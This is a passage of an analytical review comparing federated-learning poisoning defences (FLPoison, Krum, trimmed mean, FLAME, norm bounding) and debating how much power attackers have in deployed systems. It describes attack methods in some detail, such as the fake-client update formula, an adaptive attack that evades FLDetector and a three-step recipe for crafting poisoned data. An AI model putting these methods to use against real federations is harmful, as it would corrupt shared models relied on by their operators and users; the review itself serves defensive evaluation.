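The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight model poisoning attacks, both algorithms and both ways of dividing the data. Without an attack, the defences averaged 95.1% accuracy on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% |
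| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% |

FLTrust came first on both datasets, but unlike most of the others, it had the advantage of a clean server dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC did best among the defences without trusted data. On MNIST, six of the 17 defences did worse than plain averaging, including Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean.

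The number of attackers probably explains much of this. They appear to have controlled 24 of 50 clients on MNIST and 4 of 20 on CIFAR-10. The formula in A Little Is Enough allows a shift of about 1.43 standard deviations with 24 attackers among 50 clients, but only 0.16 with 4 among 20. The attack lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6% on MNIST, but only from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak CIFAR-10 result to the small shift and conclude that attackers need to tune it by hand for each dataset. But the formula depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers, so the dataset may have had little effect on the result.

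With 24 attackers among 50 clients, the proofs for several rules no longer apply. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n the number of clients, but here both sides equal 50. Bulyan would need 99 clients. Even a rule whose proof still applies can guarantee little, because no robustness coefficient can be below 24/2 = 12, which permits an error of about 3.5 times the spread of the honest updates. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, Krum and Bulyan both meet the conditions of their proofs. On CIFAR-10 in that setting, both did better than plain averaging, as did the median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean.

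Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on MNIST, from 5 to 24 of 50 clients, using Gaussian noise, sign flipping and the attack by Fang and colleagues. Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%. DnC's stability is probably due in part to the choice of attacks. Its average accuracy over all eight attacks was only 66.1% on heterogeneous MNIST data with FedSGD, so some of the five attacks left out of this test must have hurt it more.

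### When clients' data differ

The CIFAR-10 averages combine four quite different sets of results.

| Defence | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Geometric median | 66.7% | 63.4% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
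| Norm bounding | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

With FedSGD on heterogeneous data, Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging, and DnC and FLAME were barely better. All four methods compare clients' updates and keep or reject each one whole, and when honest updates differ widely, they are hard to tell from malicious ones. Norm bounding does not compare clients, and its accuracy hardly depended on how the data were divided among them.

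The training algorithm mattered as much as the data. On the same heterogeneous images, switching from FedSGD to FedAvg raised DnC's accuracy from 52.3% to 75.4% and Multi-Krum's from 46.0% to 71.5%. Part of this gain was unrelated to the attacks, because even without an attack the defences averaged 63.0% on these data with FedSGD, about ten points less than with FedAvg.

Heterogeneity also made some attacks much stronger. With FedSGD on MNIST, the defences averaged 87.9% accuracy under Min-Sum on IID data and 26.0% on heterogeneous data. Min-Sum and Min-Max both become stronger when clients' data differ, because the spread of the honest updates limits how far the malicious updates can deviate. Across both datasets, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy on heterogeneous data, the highest of any defence, followed by DnC and norm bounding at around 66%.

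### What the averages hide

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defence's worst result matters more to an operator than its average. Suppose a defence scores 93% against six attacks and 10%, no better than guessing, against two others. It averages 72%, about the same as median aggregation on MNIST. Another defence with that average might lose about 20 points to every attack without failing completely. FLPoison's main tables don't distinguish these cases. Attacks that did little harm also raise the averages. The mimic attack, for example, lowered average accuracy on MNIST by only 1.4 points.

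Averaging over defences can mislead in the same way. Gaussian noise had the lowest average accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 50.3%, which made it the strongest attack, just ahead of the attack by Fang and colleagues at 50.5%. But the classical robust rules resist Gaussian noise well, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The noise lowered accuracy mainly for other defences, such as those that look for outliers without using robust statistics. An attacker who knew that the server used the median would choose a different attack.

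The benchmark tested Krum against an attack designed to defeat it, a version of the attack by Fang and colleagues that searches for an update Krum will select. It did not tailor an attack to DnC, FLAME or FLTrust, which favours these three top-ranked defences. DnC has since failed against a newer attack, BAPerturb, and FLAME against another, XFED.

Settings affect the ranking too. Zhang and colleagues followed each original paper as closely as they could, but settings that suit one task may fail on another. On heterogeneous MNIST data, FoolsGold scored 81.1% with FedSGD, second to FLTrust, but only 41.5% with FedAvg. It did not run on CIFAR-10.

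The trimmed mean's low score on MNIST probably also comes from its settings. Removing the 24 highest and 24 lowest of 50 values would have left only the two middle values, whose average is the median. The trimmed mean should then have matched the median, but it scored 13 points lower, so the server probably trimmed too few values. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a correctly trimmed mean performs.

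### Why bucketing came last

Bucketing has one of the best guarantees for heterogeneous data, so its last place needs an explanation. FLPoison applied Krum to the group averages. The benchmark's own summary of the defences gives the condition for this combination as

2f + 2 < n/S

where S is the size of a group. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the left side is 10, and so is the right side for groups of two. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, the left side is 50 and the right side is 25. Both tests therefore break the condition for any group size above one. On MNIST, about 73% of randomly formed pairs would contain at least one attacker, so Krum would see mostly contaminated averages.

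Contaminated groups may not fully explain this result. Bucketing also averaged only 48.4% accuracy on MNIST under the seven data poisoning attacks, compared with 88.4% for Krum alone. Most of these attacks are designed to preserve accuracy, so contaminated groups should not have lowered it by another 40 points. A poor setting or a fault in the code seems more likely. In the original experiments, bucketing improved Krum's accuracy on heterogeneous MNIST data both with and without attackers, so FLPoison's result is weak evidence against the method.

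### Backdoors change the order

The next table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the seven attacks that use poisoned data, and the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10. Six of the attacks plant backdoors, and the seventh is targeted label flipping.

| Defence | Success, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 71.3% |
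| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 67.8% |
| Bulyan | 27.8% | 11.3% | 65.3% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| Median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| DnC | 53.2% | 17.6% | 69.5% |
| Geometric median | 62.5% | 51.7% | 75.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 62.2% | 69.8% |
| Centred clipping | 74.1% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| Norm bounding | 75.6% | 54.5% | 70.8% |
| CRFL | 76.0% | 63.4% | 53.9% |

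Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan were among the best defences here, although they ranked near the bottom for model poisoning on MNIST. The geometric median kept the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the attacks succeeded on more than half of their targets, a failure that an operator measuring only accuracy would have missed. CRFL, which certifies predictions against small backdoors, did no better than plain averaging against the larger ones tested here and lost about ten points of accuracy.

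In FLPoison, the trimmed mean let more attacks succeed on CIFAR-10 than plain averaging did. Dao and colleagues found the same with a fixed-patch backdoor in BackFed. FLAME did badly in BackFed but looks strong in FLPoison. FLPoison's figure is an average over attacks of very unequal strength. On CIFAR-10, an attack that uses a simple visible patch succeeded 74.2% of the time on average over the defences, while alternating minimisation, which switches between planting the backdoor and disguising it, succeeded only 5.1%.

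Multi-Krum's average of 8.6% over seven attacks means that no single attack can have succeeded more than about 60% of the time across the four CIFAR-10 settings, but one backdoor could still have worked more than half the time. One of the seven is constrain-and-scale, which almost always got past Multi-Krum in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues. Their attackers made up 30% of the clients in each round, compared with what appears to be 20% here, which may account for the difference.

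Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum where data poisoning is a concern, and FLAME where model poisoning is. But among defences that need no trusted data, only FLAME did reasonably well in both of their tables on both datasets. Its failures in other studies still make it a risky choice.

The defences differed even more in computing time than in accuracy. On IID MNIST data with FedSGD, most classical rules took 15 to 53 times as long per round as plain averaging, which is very fast. DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which runs clients' models on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.71 million times as long.

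### How researchers test their own defences

Khan and colleagues examined the experiments in 50 papers on defences and identified six choices that can make a defence look stronger than it is.

| Choice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the dataset | About 30% |
| IID data | About 50% |
| FedSGD instead of the faster FedAvg | About 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as noise or flipped labels | About 40% |
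| Tests that include a cross-device federation | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

The survey's percentages are best treated as rough estimates. Its abstract says that around 30% of the papers used only MNIST, but its list has 35 papers that used MNIST and only 6 that used no other dataset. The 30% may be MNIST's share of all dataset choices. The list also records Gaussian noise as the attack in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, although that paper's experiments used flipped and random labels.

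FLPoison avoids some of these problems, since it includes heterogeneous data, strong attacks and both algorithms. But it uses two small image datasets, has every client take part in every round, and reports no results for individual clients.

### The trimmed mean, tested again

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences under harder conditions, usually with 20% of clients malicious. The first was the trimmed mean, tested against the attack by Fang and colleagues. With FedAvg, the attack lowered accuracy by only one or two points on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. In earlier work, which trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, the same attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. FedAvg reached 98% in 50 rounds without an attack and 96% with one. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to faster training, which gives attackers less time.

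Calling MNIST "intrinsically robust" for this reason, as they do, seems too strong. In FLPoison, with close to half the clients malicious, the trimmed mean's average accuracy on MNIST was 59.1%, and BAPerturb did even more damage. MNIST is easy to defend when attackers are a modest minority and training is fast, so success on it is weak evidence of success on harder tasks.

How researchers divide the data among clients also matters. Many papers use a scheme from Fang and colleagues that sorts clients into groups, each with extra examples of one class. Khan and colleagues found that this scheme gives clients within a group nearly identical distributions, and that on CIFAR-10 almost every client holds about 500 images. A Dirichlet division gives clients different amounts of data and different sets of classes, which is closer to real federations.

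This difference had a large effect on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows the trimmed mean's accuracy at the least and most uneven settings of each scheme.

| Division of the data | No attack | Attack by Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, mild | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, very uneven | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

In the last case, the stronger attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered accuracy further, to 51%. The Dirichlet division barely affected accuracy when there was no attack, so testing only that condition would not have revealed the weakness.

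Overall accuracy can also hide the damage an attack does. On the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, the attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy from 70.8% to 42.7%. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of the ten classes, the attack looked weaker because overall accuracy fell only from 68% to 48%. But the average of the ten classes' separate accuracies fell from 52% to 27%. The one large class was easier to protect, and it dominated the overall figure.

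Accuracy also varied widely between clients. On FEMNIST, the attack reduced the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

However, in a much larger test, a word prediction task with more than 300,000 Stack Overflow users, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. How safe a defence looks therefore depends mostly on how many clients the attackers control, so plain averaging can look safe in a large federation even though the trimmed mean can look unsafe in a small one.

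### FLDetector and FedRecover, tested again

FLDetector removes clients whose updates don't match its predictions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it found every attacker and removed no honest clients, even after Khan and colleagues added noise to the data or labels. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, it missed every attacker.

Khan and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. Each malicious client computes the update the server predicts for it, then adds a harmful change about as large as the usual gap between predicted and actual updates, so its prediction error looks ordinary. They tested the attack on four datasets with both algorithms and with 5% to 20% of clients malicious. FLDetector missed at least some of the attackers in 30 of the 32 cases.

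In one of these cases, on MNIST with FedSGD and 20 attackers among 100 clients, FLDetector missed all 20 attackers and removed 45% of the honest clients. That left 44 honest clients and raised the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

FedRecover repairs a model after an attack. The server first identifies the attackers with a separate method, such as FLDetector, and then repeats the training without them. To save the remaining clients work, it estimates most of their updates from stored ones and requests exact updates only occasionally. On MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover restored it to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models remained 11 and 19 points below the accuracy of training without an attack.

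Khan and colleagues question whether FedRecover is worth using. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy when clients sent exact updates in 20% of the rounds. Retraining from scratch with only honest clients reached about 80% with the same 40 rounds of communication. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes to store the updates from 1,000 rounds on MNIST.

The repair depends on correct detection, and the attack on FLDetector casts doubt on that detection. When 30% of attackers escaped detection and the server wrongly removed 30% of honest clients, accuracy after the repair was 67%, compared with 82% without an attack. More exact updates at the start of the repair raised accuracy only to 70%.

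These tests cover only three of the 50 defences, but they show how much a result can depend on the test conditions. The trimmed mean lost more accuracy when the data were harder or more uneven. FLDetector's failure was more fundamental, because an attacker who knew how it worked could defeat it even on MNIST, where it had seemed perfect.

### What the 2026 surveys add

In their survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026) rated families of defences on how well they cope with heterogeneous data, secure aggregation, an untrustworthy server and colluding attackers. No family did best on all four. They rated robust aggregation rules low against collusion and a dishonest server, and low to medium on heterogeneous data. The ratings are based on their reading of the literature and add no new measurements that could confirm or contradict FLPoison.

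The low rating on heterogeneous data agrees with both FLPoison and the tests by Khan and colleagues. The rating on collusion is less convincing. The proofs for the trimmed mean, the median and Krum allow Byzantine clients to cooperate in any way, as long as there are few enough of them, but Mohammed and colleagues write that these rules assume malicious updates appear as isolated outliers. Their survey is right that one attacker with many fake identities can defeat these rules, because the attacker can then exceed the number of Byzantine clients that the proofs allow.

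Cryptographic methods that let others verify the aggregation received a high rating for heterogeneous data. That rating is also doubtful if it refers to stopping poisoned updates, because a proof that the server applied its rule correctly doesn't show whether an unusual update is malicious. Mohammed and colleagues do say that such methods should complement robust aggregation, not replace it.

In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a broader survey from September 2026, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues are more favourable to the classical rules. They list effectiveness on non-IID data among the advantages of rules such as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, but warn that these rules may do badly when the data differ extremely. In FLPoison's tests, however, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging with FedSGD on CIFAR-10, even though the data were only moderately heterogeneous.

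Raj P V and colleagues also write that robust methods can easily remove reversed or random gradients, whereas FLPoison ranks Gaussian noise and sign flipping among its most effective attacks. The first claim is about rules designed to resist Byzantine clients, while FLPoison's ranking uses an average that also includes defences designed for backdoors.

No rule that uses only the clients' updates can guarantee protection against a malicious majority. The survey describes a defence that identifies reliable clients from their updates and is said to withstand several poisoning attacks without an extra dataset, even when more than half the clients are malicious. That claim can't hold in general, though the defence may have succeeded against the attacks in its own experiments.

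## How much power do attackers have in deployed systems?

Most of the attacks that defeated robust rules in the tests above used 10% or more of the clients. In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues considered what such a share would mean for Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to predict the next word. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million Android devices. The researchers argued that nobody could plausibly do this, and that federated learning is "highly robust" in practice. Two of the four worked at Google, which gave them inside knowledge of such systems but also an interest in the answer.

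### The price of a phone botnet

A model poisoner has to control the software on each phone used in the attack. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. The phones must pass malware scans and tampering checks, and engineers must update the malicious code whenever the real app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the same engineers could use the phones to steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider with enough access to control 10% or more of the phones could probably also take over the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

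They therefore put the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires no break-in. For an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, while 25% would cost $6.25 billion. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real botnets. They also depend on the size of the federation. In an app with 100,000 users, an attacker could reach 10% with 10,000 phones, for $250,000.

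### One malicious client in 10,000

The tests split FEMNIST among 34,000 simulated clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round, for 500 or 1,000 rounds. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging. The model poisoners sent very large updates in a harmful direction, while the data poisoners trained on flipped labels.

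| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because they come from the paper's introduction, while its results section reports losses of only about 2% for model poisoning and about 5% for data poisoning. The paper calls a drop of three to seven points significant for a production system, so the ten-point loss on FEMNIST, if correct, and the nine-point loss on Purchase make it hard to call the system highly robust.

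The scoring favours plain averaging because each figure is the best accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that an attacker destroys in round 200 keeps its score from round 199. An operator could also return to an earlier model, but only after noticing the damage.

Small rounds also help protect the model. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, the server picks an attacker about once in 200 rounds, and the model has already learned a good deal by then. (The CIFAR-10 test had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of that is 0.1 clients, so it can't have used a fixed set of attackers.) A production system may pick 5,000 clients per round. With the same share of attackers, it would pick at least one in 39% of rounds, and the first would usually arrive within three rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that one selected attacker stops an averaged model from learning anything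 more, and that larger rounds make this attack stronger.

Clipping removes this weakness because it keeps the attackers' influence proportional to their share of the round. In tests of norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by at most one point at the practical limits, and usually by less than that even with 1% of clients malicious. The attacks included a new one that trains the model to make more errors, then rescales the update to get past the aggregation rule in use.

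Attacking for more rounds helped only a little. With 0.1% of clients malicious for 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than 5%. With 10% malicious on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding, despite its stronger guarantees.

The evidence therefore supports calling clipped averaging "highly robust" in a very large federation, but not plain averaging. Plain averaging withstood an attack by fewer than 2% of clients in the large word prediction test by Khan and colleagues, but an attacker who expects no clipping can send a huge update.

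The claim also covers only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

### Accuracy given up when nobody attacks

If attacks are rare, the accuracy a rule loses when there is no attack matters more. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the attack-free accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and moderately heterogeneous data.

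| Method | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| DnC | 86.1% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 84.6% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| CRFL | 64.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

Krum lost almost 40 points, because every step depended on a single client's 50 or so images.

The trimmed mean's perfect score may be misleading. The paper defines the rule as removing as many values from each end as there are compromised clients. If the test followed that definition with no attackers present, the server trimmed nothing and the rule was plain averaging. A server that expects attackers has to trim some honest values. Norm bounding doesn't have this problem. It also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, which would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 clients.

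### Fake clients

Cao and Gong (2022) objected in *MPAF* that the price of hijacking phones matters less if an attacker can create fake clients instead. Emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, can run many fake clients on one computer. The attacker controls these clients completely and has no malware scanner to evade.

Fake clients have no real data, so the attack uses only the shared models that the server sends out. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

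λ · (w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current shared model and λ a large number. Under plain averaging with 10% fake clients and a server step size of 1, λ = 10 would carry the model about as far as w′ in a single round. Robust rules limit each step, but the steps keep pointing towards the same place. On Purchase, 10% fake clients reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32%, even though the server knew exactly how many values to trim. Random noise, or reversing the model's last step, did little against such defences, probably because those pushes change direction from round to round. PoisonedFL, the later attack by Xie and colleagues, works in a similar way.

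Cao and Gong add that security is about the worst case. Even a tiny group of hijacked phones could ruin an averaged model if the server picked one of them near the end of training. This is a sound objection to plain averaging, but an operator who tests each new model could discard the last few rounds.

The main dispute is over how many clients an attacker can control. Controlling ten per cent of a billion-phone federation would take 100 million fake phones, which is a large undertaking even with emulators. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake accounts out, and say that a company with millions of them should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. That is good advice, but it means their result applies only to systems without fake clients. Fake accounts exist on a huge scale elsewhere, and Facebook reported removing around 6 billion in 2019,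 according to Farhadkhani and colleagues.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that each side is describing a different kind of system. They accept that nobody can inject fake clients on a large scale into Gboard or Apple's Siri, but think that apps built on third-party code and federations of social network users may be vulnerable. They support the first point by citing the 2022 study, which Houmansadr also co-wrote, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

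They also describe an attacker between the two extremes, who hijacks a few real devices, such as security cameras or routers, and adds many fake ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the real devices' data and uses its output as plausible data for the fake clients, which can then run attacks that would otherwise require genuine examples. A low limit on hijacked phones therefore protects a federation only if the server can tell a real device from an emulator. Projects that accept training work from strangers over the internet have no such limit.

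### Attackers who control only their data

Data poisoning is easier to carry out than model poisoning, because the attacker can type or photograph misleading things without modifying the app. It was also much weaker in the 2022 tests. On Purchase, it lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 0.1 points, while model poisoning with a tenth as many attackers lowered it by nine. Data poisoning was this weak even though each attacker had up to 50,000 poisoned examples, compared with the 20 to 50 examples an honest client held on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10.

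Data poisoning by up to 1% of clients had a negligible effect on those two datasets, even under plain averaging, when the amount of poisoned data was more realistic (up to 100 times an honest client's data). Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many examples a client may train on. The app can enforce this limit on the phone, because a data poisoner does not control the software.

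But flipped labels are a crude form of poison. The equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues gives a recipe for a better one, in a system where each client keeps its own model and the training pulls it towards the shared one. The attacker works in three steps:

1. Find a gradient that, sent in every round, would hold the shared model at the attacker's target.
2. Find a local model that would make the normal software send that gradient.
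3. Invent examples, label them with this local model, and train on them by the normal procedure.

If the system learns accurately from enough data, the third step reproduces the local model, and the software then sends the harmful gradient by itself. The theorem requires a convex loss and an attack whose gradients settle to a constant value, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing tactics.

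In a test on MNIST, the attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. With a linear classifier, 2,000 poisoned examples against 60,000 honest ones were enough. The poisoned examples were artificial images close to the boundaries between digits, where each label has the most influence on the model. A person would recognise them as noise, but in a federation only the attacker sees them.

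The system in this test penalised the squared distance between each client's model and the shared one, as averaging does. When Farhadkhani and colleagues penalised the unsquared distance instead, as the geometric median does, the gradient attack failed. The same protection should therefore help against both kinds of poisoning.

The theorem generally excludes deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its output, so training on the attacker's examples may not produce the parameters the attacker intended. It does apply to the last layer if the other layers stay fixed, and a similar attack worked on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network.

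*Byzantine Machine Learning* cites a 2025 paper as further evidence of an equivalence, including in training on a single machine. However, *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* proved that Byzantine attacks can still do more harm to performance on new data.

The 2022 tests and the equivalence theorem don't conflict. In their practical range, the tests had at most a few malicious clients per thousand, which trained deep networks on flipped labels. The MNIST attacker was one of eleven clients and could calculate the best poison for a simple model. The evidence suggests that data poisoners are much weaker in a large federation, at least when they want to reduce overall accuracy. It would be unwise to rely on that weakness in a small federation that trains a simple model or only a last layer.

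### Backdoors under practical constraints

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (March 2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, measured poisoning attacks again, this time including backdoors. In their threat model, the server picks attackers at random, just as it picks other clients. Attackers may share information only with one another and may not scale up their updates.

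The tests used plain FedAvg with no defence and 100 clients, and the server picked 10 of them per round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. The six datasets covered images, text and tables, and training ran for 500 or 2,000 rounds. In the "ideal" setting, clients had IID data (except on FEMNIST), similar devices and reliable connections. In the "practical" setting, the data was split among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.9, some devices did less training, and some updates failed to arrive. Chen and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds instead of using the final rate.

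In the ideal setting, several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data:

| Data | Result in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still had high success rates |
| Texas100, hospital records | The rare-input backdoor worked at every share of attackers; split triggers, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse |
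| Purchase100, shopping records | A split trigger worked well at one share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point |

Neurotoxin hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training rarely changes. Adding attackers did not always raise success rates, which often fluctuated late in training. The paper presents these results mainly as curves and gives few exact figures.

The poor results for model replacement are expected, because that attack depends on scaling up the update, which the threat model forbids. An attacker facing an undefended average would have good reason to scale. The comparison also doesn't show how much random selection matters, because the paper defines the two settings as differing only in data, devices and connections.

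To show why client selection matters, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control about 71 of 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four among the 10 selected. They also calculate that a particular client has only a 0.001% chance of being selected in five given consecutive rounds. This second figure exaggerates the attackers' difficulty, because any malicious client can continue the attack. With 10 malicious clients, the server selects at least one in about 67% of rounds, and does so five rounds in a row about 13% of the time.

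These attackers were very strong by the standards of the 2022 study. Their smallest possible share, one client in 100, is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. Over 2,000 rounds, the server would pick that client about 200 times, far more often than it would pick any one phone in a large federation. The setup is closer to a medium-sized group of organisations or a small app. The results show that backdoors remain a threat to such federations if they have no defence. Chen and colleagues left out their incomplete results for untargeted attacks, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier findings on accuracy.

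### When one member is a fifth of the federation

A cross-silo federation might consist of competing banks or, as in the MELLODDY project, drug companies. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in this setting because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. An outsider would have to break into a member's systems and keep access throughout training, which is harder than stealing data once. A dishonest member would risk a lawsuit, or prosecution if it hacked another member.

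They therefore tested only data poisoning by the members' own customers. In their example, 50 organisations have 50 users each, and 50 of the 2,500 users are malicious, either one per organisation or all in the same one. Data poisoning had no noticeable effect in either arrangement, even with plain averaging.

That result depends on having 50 organisations. If all the malicious users belong to one of them, they corrupt 2% of the updates, whereas one malicious hospital in a group of five corrupts 20%. With one Byzantine member among five, no rule can have a robustness coefficient below one third, the same limit as with four among 20. The limit rises to 1 with one among three, and no guarantee is possible with one among two. Krum's original proof covers one Byzantine member only if the group has at least five members.

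Contracts deter deliberate attacks but do not prevent mistakes. A hospital that scales its images wrongly or changes how it codes diagnoses can unintentionally send harmful updates in every round. But the operator knows every member by name, so it can investigate a strange update and ask the hospital about it, which is impossible with a million anonymous phones.

### What deployed systems run

In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that averaging was the only aggregation rule used in real applications, citing documents about Gboard, Siri, IBM's framework and the Chinese bank WeBank. Mozaffari and colleagues repeated the claim in 2024. The documents cited in 2022 date from 2017 to 2021, and companies need not announce changes to their defences, so these documents can't establish what the systems use in late 2026.

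The best recent evidence is Chen and colleagues' list of 14 platforms that operators can choose from, nine from companies and five from universities or academic projects. Only three list a robust rule. IBM's offers Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower offer Krum and Bulyan. The platforms from Google, Microsoft, WeBank, Huawei, ByteDance and Baidu list none. Operators may not switch on a robust rule even where one is available, and Krum and Bulyan are among the rules that lost the most accuracy when there was no attack.

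Some systems may have a partial defence as a side effect of differential privacy, which 12 of the 14 platforms support and which normally involves clipping. If the server clips each client's update, this is norm bounding, the low-compute defence that did well in the 2022 tests, but a malicious client can skip the clipping if it is left to clients. Four of the nine company platforms also offer secure aggregation, which would prevent the server from running Krum in the usual way.

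The 2022 and 2026 studies both rely on simulations, and neither describes a real poisoning attack on a deployed federation. A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence of safety, because operators can easily miss a small loss of accuracy or a backdoor.
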